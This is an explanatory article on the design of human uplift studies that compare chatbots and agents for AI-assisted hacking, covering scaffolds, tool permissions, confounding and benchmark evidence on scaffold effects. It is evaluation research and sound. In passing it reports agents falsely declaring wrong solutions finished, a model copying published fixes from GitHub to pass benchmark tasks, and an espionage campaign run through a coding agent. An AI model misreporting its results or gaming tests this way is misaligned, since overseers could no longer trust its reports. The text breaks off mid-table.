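# Confounding by scaffolding and tool permissions in chat versus agent comparisons of AI hacking uplift

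## What chat and agent conditions are in a hacking uplift study

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures uplift, the difference in task performance between people with a given form of access to an AI system and comparable people without it. Uplift can be zero or negative, which is why Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the name a misnomer. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, called arms, with different kinds of access, then give everyone the same exercise and compare the results. In a hacking uplift study, the exercise is an attack on a practice system, and the usual purpose is to learn whether a model would make a would-be attacker more capable.

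Random assignment makes the people in each arm comparable. If volunteers chose their own arm, the more skilled or more curious might choose the AI, and the result would partly reflect those differences. Chance can still leave small groups unbalanced, so some teams match people first. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Automation*, a study of penetration testing, which is the authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. They sorted 40 participants into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and then randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours, an identical attack machine and a separate copy of the same target network.

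Participants in the no-AI arm work without AI but usually keep ordinary internet access. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies, who described comparison groups that had basic internet search, other software or even human experts. Someone with a search engine can already find tutorials, so an AI tool will tend to help that person less than someone working from memory. Internet access also makes it easy to cheat by opening a chatbot in another tab. The interviewees suggested remedies such as restricted laptops and site blocking.

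Many hacking exercises are capture-the-flag tasks: the participant has to find a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. Either the string is right or it is not. Yu and colleagues chose an open-ended test instead, closer to professional work, and then needed two experts to grade the severity of each finding and a third to review their disagreements. A flag spares researchers that judgement, at some cost in realism, and turns uplift into a subtraction:

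*uplift = success rate with AI access − success rate without it*

Suppose 20% of the no-AI arm finds the flag, compared with 35% of people with a chatbot and 55% of people with an agent. The chatbot's uplift is then 15 percentage points and the agent's is 35. The no-AI rate cancels out of the 20-point difference between them, so the validity of the comparison between chat and agent depends on how the researchers set up the two AI arms.

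In a chat arm, participants converse with a model and carry out its suggestions themselves. In an agent arm, they set goals for a model that runs commands, reads the results and continues by itself. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all participants failed the harder challenges with 2025 chatbots. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) solved the same challenges in under an hour each with an agent and newer models. Because the models changed along with the move from chat to agent, these two results don't show how much the agent contributed.

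### One step through both arms

One step that is harmless on a practice machine is listing the services it runs, such as a web server or a file server. The participant sits at a workstation, and the practice machine is a second computer on a closed network.

In the chat arm, the participant asks how to list the services. The chat product sends the model that question along with the earlier conversation and a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the participant types. The model returns text containing a command, but nothing happens on the workstation until the participant copies the command into a terminal, fills in the practice machine's address and runs it. If the program is missing, an error appears, and the participant can fix the problem or paste the error into the chat. Once they have the list, they paste all of it, or just the lines that look important,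 into the chat and ask what it means.

In the agent arm, the participant types the goal and software does the carrying. That software is the scaffold (many engineers say harness): it builds the model's context, passes on its tool calls, handles errors and determines when to stop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for software work. Applied to the practice machine, it runs like this:

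1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the shell may touch, the current folder and the participant's goal.
2. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular command.
3. The scaffold runs the command in a shell, first asking the participant for approval if the settings require it.
4. The scaffold appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.
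5. The cycle repeats until the model returns an ordinary message with no tool call in it. The scaffold shows that message to the participant, who can reply and start another round.

If the listing program is missing in the agent arm, the model receives the error directly and may install the program with its next tool call, so the participant may never notice. Bolin points out that a single message from the participant can set off hundreds of tool calls. In the chat arm, the participant has to run every command in the terminal.

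*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, treats an agent as a model plus a harness and stresses that "a proposal is not an executed action". Something has to check the proposed command, run it, observe the outcome and recover from failure. The scaffold does most of this in the agent arm, while the chat participant does it by hand, replacing part of the scaffold. A skilled participant might trim the output sensibly and catch a wrong address, while a novice might paste half an error message and give up.

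### The components that can differ

Nine things in the walk-through can differ between the arms. The entries below describe a typical pairing of an ordinary chatbot with a command-line agent, but researchers can change most of these settings.

| Component | What it covers | Typical chat arm | Typical agent arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model and its settings, such as reasoning effort | Whatever the chat product offers | Whatever the agent software offers |
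| System prompt | Standing instructions ahead of the participant's words | General rules for conversation | Instructions for working in a shell |
| Scaffold | The software around the model | Keeps the conversation and displays replies | Runs the whole loop |
| Tools | Operations the model can call | Perhaps web search or a closed code environment | Shell, file editing, perhaps web search |
| Tool permissions | What the AI may do without a person | Nothing on the workstation | Run commands, install software or reach the network, within set limits |
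| Context handling | Which earlier material reaches the model | Whatever the participant pastes, plus the chat history | Command output, until the scaffold shortens it |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, time, money, turns or attempts | Message limits and the clock | Token or spending limits and the clock |
| Safeguards | The model's refusals and the provider's filters | Those of the chat product | Those of the agent product |
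| Person's role | What is left for the participant to do | Ask, copy, run, read, paste | Set goals, approve, watch, correct |

Tools and tool permissions are easy to confuse. An agent may have a shell but be unable to list the services on the practice machine because the shell has no network route to it. Or the agent may have the route but need the participant's approval for each command, which adds back some of the waiting found in the chat arm.

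Context handling is needed because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens (the fragments into which software cuts text) in one call, a limit called its context window. The output of each command makes the prompt longer. Past a set threshold, Codex replaces the accumulated material with a shorter version, which Bolin calls compaction. A chat participant who pastes back ten lines out of two hundred also shortens the record, but selects the lines by hand.

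Safeguards are partly outside the researchers' control. Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it supported authorised testing without frequent safety-related interruptions. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a public model began refusing more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. Such a change can affect only one arm if the two arms use different products.

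The person's role varies within an arm as well as between arms. Yu and colleagues distinguish four ways of working with a model, in order of increasing autonomy: local assistance, delegating a subtask, deciding jointly and delegating the whole goal. When they coded what participants typed to the agent, their categories included approving an action, steering the next step, checking a result, correcting an error, supplying information and restricting what the agent did. Two people with the same agent can therefore have quite different roles, with one reading every command and the other setting a goal and leaving the agent unsupervised.

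Some studies also run an agent without a participant. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), people worked through a live capture-the-flag competition with an AI assistant while autonomous agents attempted the same challenges for a separate scoreboard. Such a run measures what the model and scaffold can do alone. It is a useful reference point, but it is not an agent arm because it has no participant whose performance could change.

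### Why the product's name does not settle the condition

Products called "chat" have been able to do more than talk for some time. In January 2026, the software developer Simon Willison found that ordinary ChatGPT could run shell commands, install packages and download files inside a container, a walled-off computing environment on the provider's side. The container could not make outbound network requests. A later user complaint on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests*, describes a similar split, with an offline shell separate from web search. For the practice machine, the participant must still run the listing command, because such a chatbot's shell cannot reach the target. If the task is to decode a file, the same chatbot could do the whole job itself once the participant had uploaded the file.

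Chat products have since gained more agent features. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), from 16 October GPT-6 Pro in the chat tab used tools better and could run several agents in parallel on parts of a task. A researcher who describes the chat arm only as "ChatGPT" has not specified whether the model is allowed to run code, search the web or start agents, and the answer may change during the study.

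Chat and agent tools can also run different models under the same subscription. On 22 September OpenAI introduced GPT-6 models for Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT that carry out longer tasks and coding, and described them as separate from the models in Chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* (2026) list GPT-6.1 Terra as available in Work and Codex but not in Chat. So if researchers give all participants the same plan but assign half to Chat and half to Codex, they may well be comparing two models unintentionally.

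Participants are in a chat arm if they carry out the model's suggestions themselves, and the researchers have to enforce that through settings. A chatbot with a working code environment is a mixed case, but it can still serve as a chat condition if the study records which tools were on and what those tools could access.

### Elicitation and confounding

A model's performance also depends on elicitation, which is the effort that goes into getting it to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, scaffold, budget and user training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's elicitation policy, which mentions extra training on the skill in question, better prompts, several agents working together and "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance". The policy also ties the effort to the resources that real attackers would have, so more effort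 is not automatically better.

In a human study, elicitation also includes training participants to use the AI well. The live competition gave participants a two-minute training video on the assistant, while another study might give them a day of practice. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected little uplift for a complete novice to AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Elicitation can easily become unequal by accident, for example if an engineer spends three weeks refining the agent's scaffold while participants in the chat arm are given only an account.

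That is one way confounding can arise. The word has several technical senses. The one that fits here is from IUPAC's toxicology glossary, where *confounding* describes a situation in which several causes act together in a set of data and their separate contributions cannot logically be distinguished. Suppose a household replaces its boiler and insulates its loft in the same month, and the heating bill falls by a third. The saving is real, but nobody can tell from the bill how much of it came from the boiler, so the bill is little help to a neighbour who plans to replace only the boiler.

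Random assignment does not remove this problem. If a city chose at random which houses received both a new boiler and insulation, it could reliably estimate their combined effect but not the effect of each. To separate them, it would also need some houses with the new boiler and no insulation. The same problem affects a trial that randomly gives half its participants a chatbot with an older model and the other half an agent with a newer one. Guo and colleagues note that changing the harness can improve performance even when the model stays the same, so neither the harness nor the model can be ruled out as a cause of any difference between the groups. Recruiting more participants would make the estimate of the combined effect more precise but would not separate the two causes.

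## Deciding which effect the comparison should estimate

The chatbot trial by Aguirre and colleagues and the later agent retest by Sperisen and colleagues both come from RAND, a non-profit research institute. They used the same challenges, which makes it natural to use them to compare chat with agents, but they differed in more than the interface and the models.

### The two RAND studies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the trial to learn how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues set 157 participants challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The challenges made up three attack chains, each a series of questions covering a whole operation. Participants had up to eight hours. Half had access to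 AI models, which they used as chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

AI access made little measurable difference to whether people finished a chain. On the easiest chain, completion rates with AI were 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

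That does not show there was no uplift. If the two skill groups were equal in size, about 39 novices had AI and about 39 did not. The 95% margin of error on the difference between novices with and without AI could then be as large as plus or minus 22 points, so an estimate of 18 points would be compatible with anything from no uplift to 40 points. The gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain, and Aguirre and colleagues present it only as limited evidence that AI helps novices more.

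The harder chains have a different problem, the floor effect. Shadish, Cook and Campbell's standard textbook, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (2002), describes how real differences can't appear when almost everyone scores near the bottom of a scale. A chatbot could have taken people halfway along a chain without changing the number who finished. The trial shows some sign of this, since novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, some combination of basic skills and the motivation to carry on.

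Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish who would otherwise have failed, the finishers with AI were weaker on average, and the ratios understate the help they received. Random assignment does not prevent this bias, because the ratios include only people who finished. Safeguards also hindered participants with AI. Half of them met a refusal, and 40% of those who did needed three or more follow-ups.

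In April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues returned to the challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it simple prompts containing no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only to get around hung processes. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model charges totaled less than $20.

| | Trial, 2025–26 | Retest, April 2026 |
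|---|---|---|
| Model | Several 2025 models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Scaffold | Chatbots | Claude Code |
| Who ran the commands | The participant | The agent |
| Operator | Novices and technical participants | Researchers, with light oversight |
| Budget | Up to eight hours per person | Used under an hour per challenge and under $20 in all |
| Safeguards | Refusals for half of those with AI | Perhaps different, given new models and another product |
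| Comparison group | Randomly assigned people without AI | None |

RAND's main conclusion holds under all these changes because it is about what is possible. In April 2026, publicly available models in a publicly available agent could solve every one of these challenges quickly and cheaply from prompts that almost anyone could write. Sperisen and colleagues also concluded that evaluations need active defenders and that capture-the-flag tasks may be nearing saturation, the point where they are so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong systems. Later results are consistent with this. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network on their own, although AISI had hardened it and had not planted a way in.

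RAND goes further and concludes that people without security expertise can now solve the challenges if they can install Claude Code. This inference is reasonable, because the prompts required no expertise and novices without AI are unlikely to have become able to finish the harder chains in the few months between the studies. But no novice took part in the retest, so it did not measure uplift. A novice might not notice that a process has hung, interrupt a run that was going well, or believe a false report of success.

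Sperisen and colleagues name agents in their title and "capabilities as of April 2026" in their opening sentence, and their results could reflect the agent, the newer models or both. The results do not show that the chat window held the 2025 participants back, or that the newer models would have failed in one. Two other reports give reason to suspect that the models account for a good part of the change. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from the AI security company Irregular, describes private challenges that earlier models could not solve under the company's test constraints and newer models can. In biology, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed a 2025 trial in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice, while 2026 models were more accurate. Better advice would help a chat participant too, though how much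 it would help on RAND's challenges is unknown.

The time and cost figures also need care, because Sperisen and colleagues saw a model save time and money by exploiting the progress that an earlier, different model had left behind on the same target. For defenders, this means a badly cleaned-up break-in can make the next one cheaper. Reusing earlier progress also contaminates model comparisons, because the later model's result partly reflects the earlier one's work and the order of the runs could decide which looks better. Researchers can prevent this by restoring the target before every attempt or by providing separate copies, as Yu and colleagues did in their penetration-testing study.

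### Writing the four effects down

Statisticians handle questions like this with potential outcomes, the results that the same person would get under each possible condition. Only one of them ever happens. For a study of chat and agents, let

*Y(m, s, p, b)*

be 1 if a participant finds the flag when working with model *m* in scaffold *s*, with tool permissions *p* and budget *b*, and 0 otherwise. The system prompt and context handling go with the scaffold, the tools go with the permissions, and the safeguards go with the model. If the chat and agent products apply different safeguards to the same model, safeguards need a letter of their own.

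*E[Y]* is what the success rate would be if every participant worked under that condition. In the table below, 0 marks the chat arm's setting and 1 the agent arm's. A letter with no number has the same setting on both sides of the comparison.

| Effect | Contrast | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Package effect | *E[Y(m1, s1, p1, b1)] − E[Y(m0, s0, p0, b0)]* | How much better do people do with the whole agent condition? |
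| Model effect | *E[Y(m1, s, p, b)] − E[Y(m0, s, p, b)]* | What does the newer model add in the same software? |
| Interface effect | *E[Y(m, s1, p, b)] − E[Y(m, s0, p, b)]* | What does working through an agent add? |
| Permission effect | *E[Y(m, s, p1, b)] − E[Y(m, s, p0, b)]* | What does letting the AI act without asking add? |

Researchers have to say which settings they held fixed, because the estimated effect may depend on them. For example, a newer model might increase uplift more in an agent, where one early mistake can spoil a long run, than in chat, where the participant may catch the mistake.

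Comparing chat directly with an agent that runs commands freely, using the same model and budget, combines the interface effect with the permission effect. Adding an agent that must ask a person before every command separates them. This agent has the same permissions as the AI in a strict chat arm, which can do nothing on the workstation without a person. The agent and chat arms then differ only in whether the person reads a proposed command and presses a key or copies commands and pastes results. Letting the agent run commands without asking changes only the permissions.

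Knowing the package effect leaves the other effects wide open. Suppose 35% of participants succeed with an older model in chat and 55% with a newer model in an agent, on equal budgets. The package effect is 20 points. Here are three invented sets of results for the combinations that nobody tested:

| Newer model in chat | Older model in agent | Source of the 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35% | The model |
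| 35% | 55% | The move from chat to agent |
| 35% | 35% | Only the two changes together |

A two-arm trial would return the same 35% and 55% in every row. Distinguishing the rows requires more arms, as in a factorial design, which tests the combinations. In the last row, it makes no sense to ask what share of the gain is due to the model, because neither change would have had any effect alone. Hard tasks could easily follow this pattern, since a much better model may still fail in chat and a good agent setup may fail with a weak model.

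### What random assignment settles

Random assignment makes the arms comparable, so the difference between their success rates is an unbiased estimate of the package effect, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions of the study. But if no participant used the newer model in chat, the difference provides no information about that condition.

VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, work out the general theory. In one of their examples, patients all have "surgery", but different surgeons give them different treatments. They show that a study can estimate the overall effect of surgery without recording who operated. In observational data, the analysis must account for whatever influences both the treatment and the outcome, including anything that affects the outcome only through the choice of surgeon. Randomisation removes those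 shared influences, so the difference in average outcomes is enough. It estimates how average outcomes would differ between everyone having surgery, each with the surgeon they would have got, and nobody having it.

VanderWeele and Hernan call this an effect at the level of the policy. The effect of surgery by one particular surgeon is an effect at the level of the regime. Estimating it also requires a record of who operated on whom and comparable patients for each surgeon.

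RAND's trial had versions of treatment in this sense, since "AI access" covered at least five models. Its uplift estimates apply to that mixture and don't show the effect of GPT-5 alone. Comparing GPT-5 users with Sonnet 3.7 users would isolate the effect of the model only if the two groups were comparable, for instance because the researchers had also assigned the models at random. Settings that participants choose raise the same problem. If people in an agent arm can switch off approval requests, the more experienced may do so more often, and comparing those who did with those who didn't would mix the effect of the permission with differences in skill.

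VanderWeele and Hernan also warn that a treatment can beat the control on average even though some rarely used version of the control would beat the treatment. So an agent might outperform the chat arm in a trial and still do worse than a chat setup with good prompts and a day of practice, if hardly anyone in that trial had such a setup.

"Confounding" can refer to two different problems. In classical confounding, something outside the treatment affects both who gets it and how well they do, as can happen when participants choose their own arm, and the estimate of the package effect is wrong. With a bundled treatment, that estimate can be sound but mislabeled, because the researchers tested "an agent with a newer model" and reported the effect of "an agent". Random assignment addresses classical confounding but doesn't fix the mislabeling, which requires another arm or, failing that, an accurate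 label.

Shadish and colleagues make much the same distinction. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment, as people received it, caused the difference, while construct validity concerns whether the researchers' name for the treatment fits. An influence threatens internal validity if it could have occurred without the treatment and produced the same result. Something that arrives with the treatment is part of it, and leaving it out of the description threatens construct validity. A psychotherapy client, for example, gets the framed degrees, the payment arrangements and the room along with the conversation, and an experiment tests them all together as one "molar package".

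Participants' reactions to their assignment are also part of the package. People in a chat arm who learn that others have an agent may become discouraged, or they may try harder to show they can manage without one. These two reactions would change the measured gap in opposite directions.

A trial that randomly assigns people to an older model in chat or a newer model in an agent has only the labelling problem. A comparison between RAND's two studies has both problems, because the whole package changed and people were not randomly assigned to the trial or the retest. The operators and dates were different, and one study scored people while the other scored an agent. Randomisation within the trial cannot remove these differences between the studies.

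An accurate description of the package can still claim too much if it treats one product as a whole class. Any single example of a concept leaves out some of its features and adds irrelevant ones, a problem Shadish and colleagues call mono-operation bias. The retest used Claude Code, so it is evidence about agents in general to the extent that other agents produce similar results.

### When the package is the right target

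Many people in security would say that separating these effects misses the point, because attackers use whole products. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US consultancy Booz Allen, argues that "the real unit of cyber risk is increasingly the full AI system", meaning the model with its harness, tools and autonomy. It also argues that testing models in isolation understates the danger.

In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored espionage campaign whose operators had used Claude Code against targets around the world with little human intervention. The operators used about as many techniques as medium-risk actors, but Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score because of how they used an agent to link the stages of the attack. Anthropic expects scaffolding to become what distinguishes one attacker from another.

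Experimenters in other fields have long taken the same view. Cook and Shadish (1994), in *Social Experiments*, note that field trials usually test "a global package of many components" because the researchers want to find something that will reduce a stubborn problem such as drug abuse or poor school performance. Identifying which component caused the effect is a separate task that the logic of an experiment doesn't require.

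This argument is persuasive for questions about present danger. A hospital that wants to know whether its likely attackers have become more capable since last year needs an estimate of the package effect, regardless of whether the model or the harness produced it.

However, the package has to resemble what attackers use. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report to Congress from the US government's audit office, describes a low-skill attacker who used several commercial AI services in one campaign in February 2026. A trial that limits each participant to one product would not test that kind of use. The estimate can also go out of date quickly, because it applies to one combination of versions and a provider can change any of them.

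### Matching the effect to the decision

Before recruiting participants, researchers can write down the exact difference they want to estimate, including every setting. For example, they could compare the share of novices who find the flag within eight hours using Opus 4.6 in an agent that asks before each command with the share who do so using Opus 4.6 in chat, with the same tools and token limit. Decision-makers can then check whether that difference is the number they need.

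| Decision | Effect needed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model | Model effect | New model against the best one already available, in the same capable agent |
| Where to put safeguards | Interface effect | Same model in chat and in an agent |
| Who may use an agent | Package effect | The agent against whatever people would use instead |
| What an agent may do unasked | Permission effect | Same agent with and without approval requests |
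| How risk will develop | Model and interface effects | Older and newer models, each in chat and in an agent |

A developer that releases a model through an API has limited control over the scaffolds in which other people will run it. The model effect therefore matters for release, and a weak scaffold is a poor place to measure it. Developers also set absolute thresholds. According to Irregular's *Offense at Scale*, OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities defines its "High" cyber level partly by whether a model can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems. If a threshold concerns how much a model helps people, the developer also needs to measure uplift over a no-AI arm, with the AI arm using the strongest package a realistic attacker could assemble.

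If the same model helps people far more through an agent than through chat, stricter safeguards on the agent product are likely to do more good than stricter safeguards on chat. Measuring a safeguard's effect requires a different comparison, in which only the safeguard changes. Refusals made RAND's participants less efficient, but it is unknown how many more of them would have finished a chain without refusals. Finding out would require a group using the same models with the refusals removed.

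A study meant to inform rules on who can use agents should compare agents with chatbots, because someone who cannot get an agent will probably use a chatbot. Comparing agents with no AI would exaggerate what the rule prevents. The study should also estimate the effect separately for novices and skilled people, because a rule that reserves agents for verified professionals does the most good if novices gain the most from them.

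Forecasters need to estimate the effects of models and interfaces separately because the two change at different speeds. In May 2026, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported an estimate by the non-profit METR that AI capability in software engineering had been doubling roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would almost have quadrupled in the eight months between August 2025, the date of the trial's frontier models, and the retest. Forecasters who attribute the whole difference between RAND's studies to better models would therefore expect another jump before long, while those who attribute it to the arrival of agents might expect no more. The token budget matters too, since AISI's researchers said that without a cap, success rates would rise too high for their capability measure to be reliable.

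## Choosing the scaffold and knowing how much it can change the result

Both AI arms have a scaffold, and a research team can pick a good or a poor one for either. Experiments that ran the same model in several scaffolds give a sense of how much of a gap between chat and agent could come from that choice. The differences between scaffolds ranged from almost nothing to tens of percentage points. They tend to be large when one scaffold lacks something the task needs and small when all the scaffolds work well. These experiments tested agents working alone, so a person using the agent could make the differences smaller or larger.

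### How a scaffold changes the outcome

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues built three scaffolds and ran three models in each. The agents attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs and automated tests check the fixes. All had the same 50-step limit. The scores are averages over two runs.

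| | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps in the prompt | All of them, in order | Summaries, plus the five most relevant old steps | Same as improved |
| Tool descriptions | Long, for every tool | Short, for relevant tools | Same as improved |
| Failed commands | Raw error, no retry | Clearer error, up to three attempts | Also returns to an earlier checkpoint |
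| Checks on the work | None | Format only | Self-check at each step, alerts for repeated actions |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Context construction determines what information the model has at each step. In the minimal scaffold, models often found a plausible fix and then ran out of steps, lost track of something important in the long history, or broke another part of the program. The improved scaffold left most of the history out of the prompt. It used about a third fewer tokens in total, and scores still rose by 3.5 to 7 points.

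Tool format matters because a model's request wastes a step if the software can't read it. The improved scaffold used a stricter format and shorter tool descriptions, which made such requests less common.

Error recovery and self-checking stop a model from building on a mistake. In the improved scaffold, models sometimes treated a failed command as useful evidence or accepted a fix that broke other tests. The full scaffold often caught these problems before the model submitted its work. With the practice machine described earlier, a model might scan the wrong address, get an empty list, and conclude without checking the address that the machine runs no services. A chat participant might make the same mistake or notice it.

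The logs support these explanations, but each new scaffold changed several components at once, so the scores can't show how much any one component contributed.

Some scaffolds also use sub-agents, which are extra model sessions that each handle part of the task in a separate context. Claude Code can start them to search files or plan the next steps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that adding a sub-agent for searching code raised scores by about 2 points on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks.

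Stopping rules determine when an agent gives up, continues or declares success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. With OpenHands-SDK, one model submitted wrong solutions as finished on 6 of the 50 tasks and the other did so on 8, but this never happened with the other two scaffolds. When a model in Goose got stuck, it usually stopped. This difference could matter more when a novice is in charge, because a novice may believe a false report of success.

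A scaffold can do so much of a task that the choice of model hardly affects the result. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, gave seven models a data-collection task in a scaffold that retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results by itself. All seven submitted identical data and got perfect scores. When the models had to do these jobs themselves, four still got perfect scores, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 out of 1, and the other two scored zero. A hacking scaffold with a fixed sequence of attack steps could hide differences between models in the same way, and a study that used one might wrongly conclude that a newer model adds nothing.

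### Evidence that the scaffold matters a lot

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also collected public results, in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. Changing the scaffold changed its score by 9.5 points, more than the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of the six leading models in SEAL.

The gaps are larger on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in more than one scaffold. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold for software engineering, and 34% in the leaderboard's generalist scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points. A 34-point gap is 17 tasks out of 50, too many to attribute to chance.

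Still, different teams built these scaffolds, which may also have differed in tools and network access. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved in the original SWE-bench Pro. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. A scaffold with web access could therefore score higher without helping the model program better. It is unknown whether this affected the Opus 4.5 comparison.

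The largest contrast comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games that players must work out without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in one adapted to its provider. In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted scaffold also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The adapted scaffold also cost less, at $17,000 to $23,000 per test compared with $26,000 to $50,000.

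OpenAI had already objected to the standard scaffold over an earlier model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in a setup that discarded its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize now reports results from the two scaffolds separately because they measure different things. The standard scaffold compares models under the same restrictions, but its results are a poor guide to what someone could achieve with software that keeps the reasoning.

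Other evidence for large scaffold effects is weaker than it looks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on general assistant tasks, such as finding information online and reading files. The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, but it shrinks to 14 points if runs affected by a software defect are counted as failures instead of being left out. Opus did worst in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and clearly better in the other two scaffolds, which plan first. But the ReAct scaffold had a web browser while the planning scaffolds had web search, so the tools could account for some or all of the gap.

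Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tried four scaffolds on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score from 0.667 to 0.400, the largest change for any of the three models. With 15 tasks in each condition, that is a difference of four tasks. When they reran one combination of model and scaffold unchanged, its score went from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. None of the differences they tested between scaffolds was statistically significant. All three models did worst in the same scaffold, which suggests that the choice of scaffold may matter, but the experiment is too small to measure the size of the effect.

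### Evidence that it matters little

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear advantage for commercial agents over researchers' scaffolds, though many people expect a large one because so much work has gone into the commercial agents. The comparison used time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in its own ReAct scaffold, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a scaffold in which sub-agents propose and rate several actions before one is carried out.

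METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data to see how much chance could explain the differences. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so there was no sign that either was better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe may have been slightly better, but the difference was not significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

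METR points out that Claude Code and Codex are designed for a person who checks in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. These products could therefore do better in an uplift study than in runs without a user, because a participant can accept the offer.

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed the faulty SWE-bench Pro tasks, blocked web access and ran three models in three scaffolds on the remaining 642 tasks. GLM-5.3's score varied by about 1 point across scaffolds and Kimi K3's by 1.7 points. The score of Inkling, the weakest of the three models, varied by 7.5 points.

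The choice of scaffold can change token use much more than accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, with almost the same success rate. If participants have a fixed token allowance, a scaffold that uses twice as many tokens could lower their success rate, even though the model solves just as many tasks when it has enough tokens.

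Vats and Golev report a much larger difference in token use, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. But their figures for Goose work out to only about 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly few for an agent that normally resends its instructions and history each turn, so Goose probably counts tokens differently. OpenCode used 1.4 to 1.8 times as many tokens as OpenHands-SDK, which is more believable because both scaffolds report the same kind of total. Success rates differed by no more than 8 points across all three scaffolds.

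### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers express the size of an effect. If every model runs in every scaffold, the variance of the average scores splits into three parts:

*variance of scores = model part + scaffold part + interaction part*

The interaction part is large when a scaffold helps some models more than others. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that, on average, scores varied 7.8 times as much between scaffolds as between models. Dan and colleagues found that the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance and the model 2.7%. But they were explaining why individual attempts succeeded or failed, and most of that variation comes from the difficulty of the task and from chance. Each paper gives enough scores to work out both kinds of share:

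| | Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Dan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of variance in average scores** | | |
| Model | 3% | 80% |
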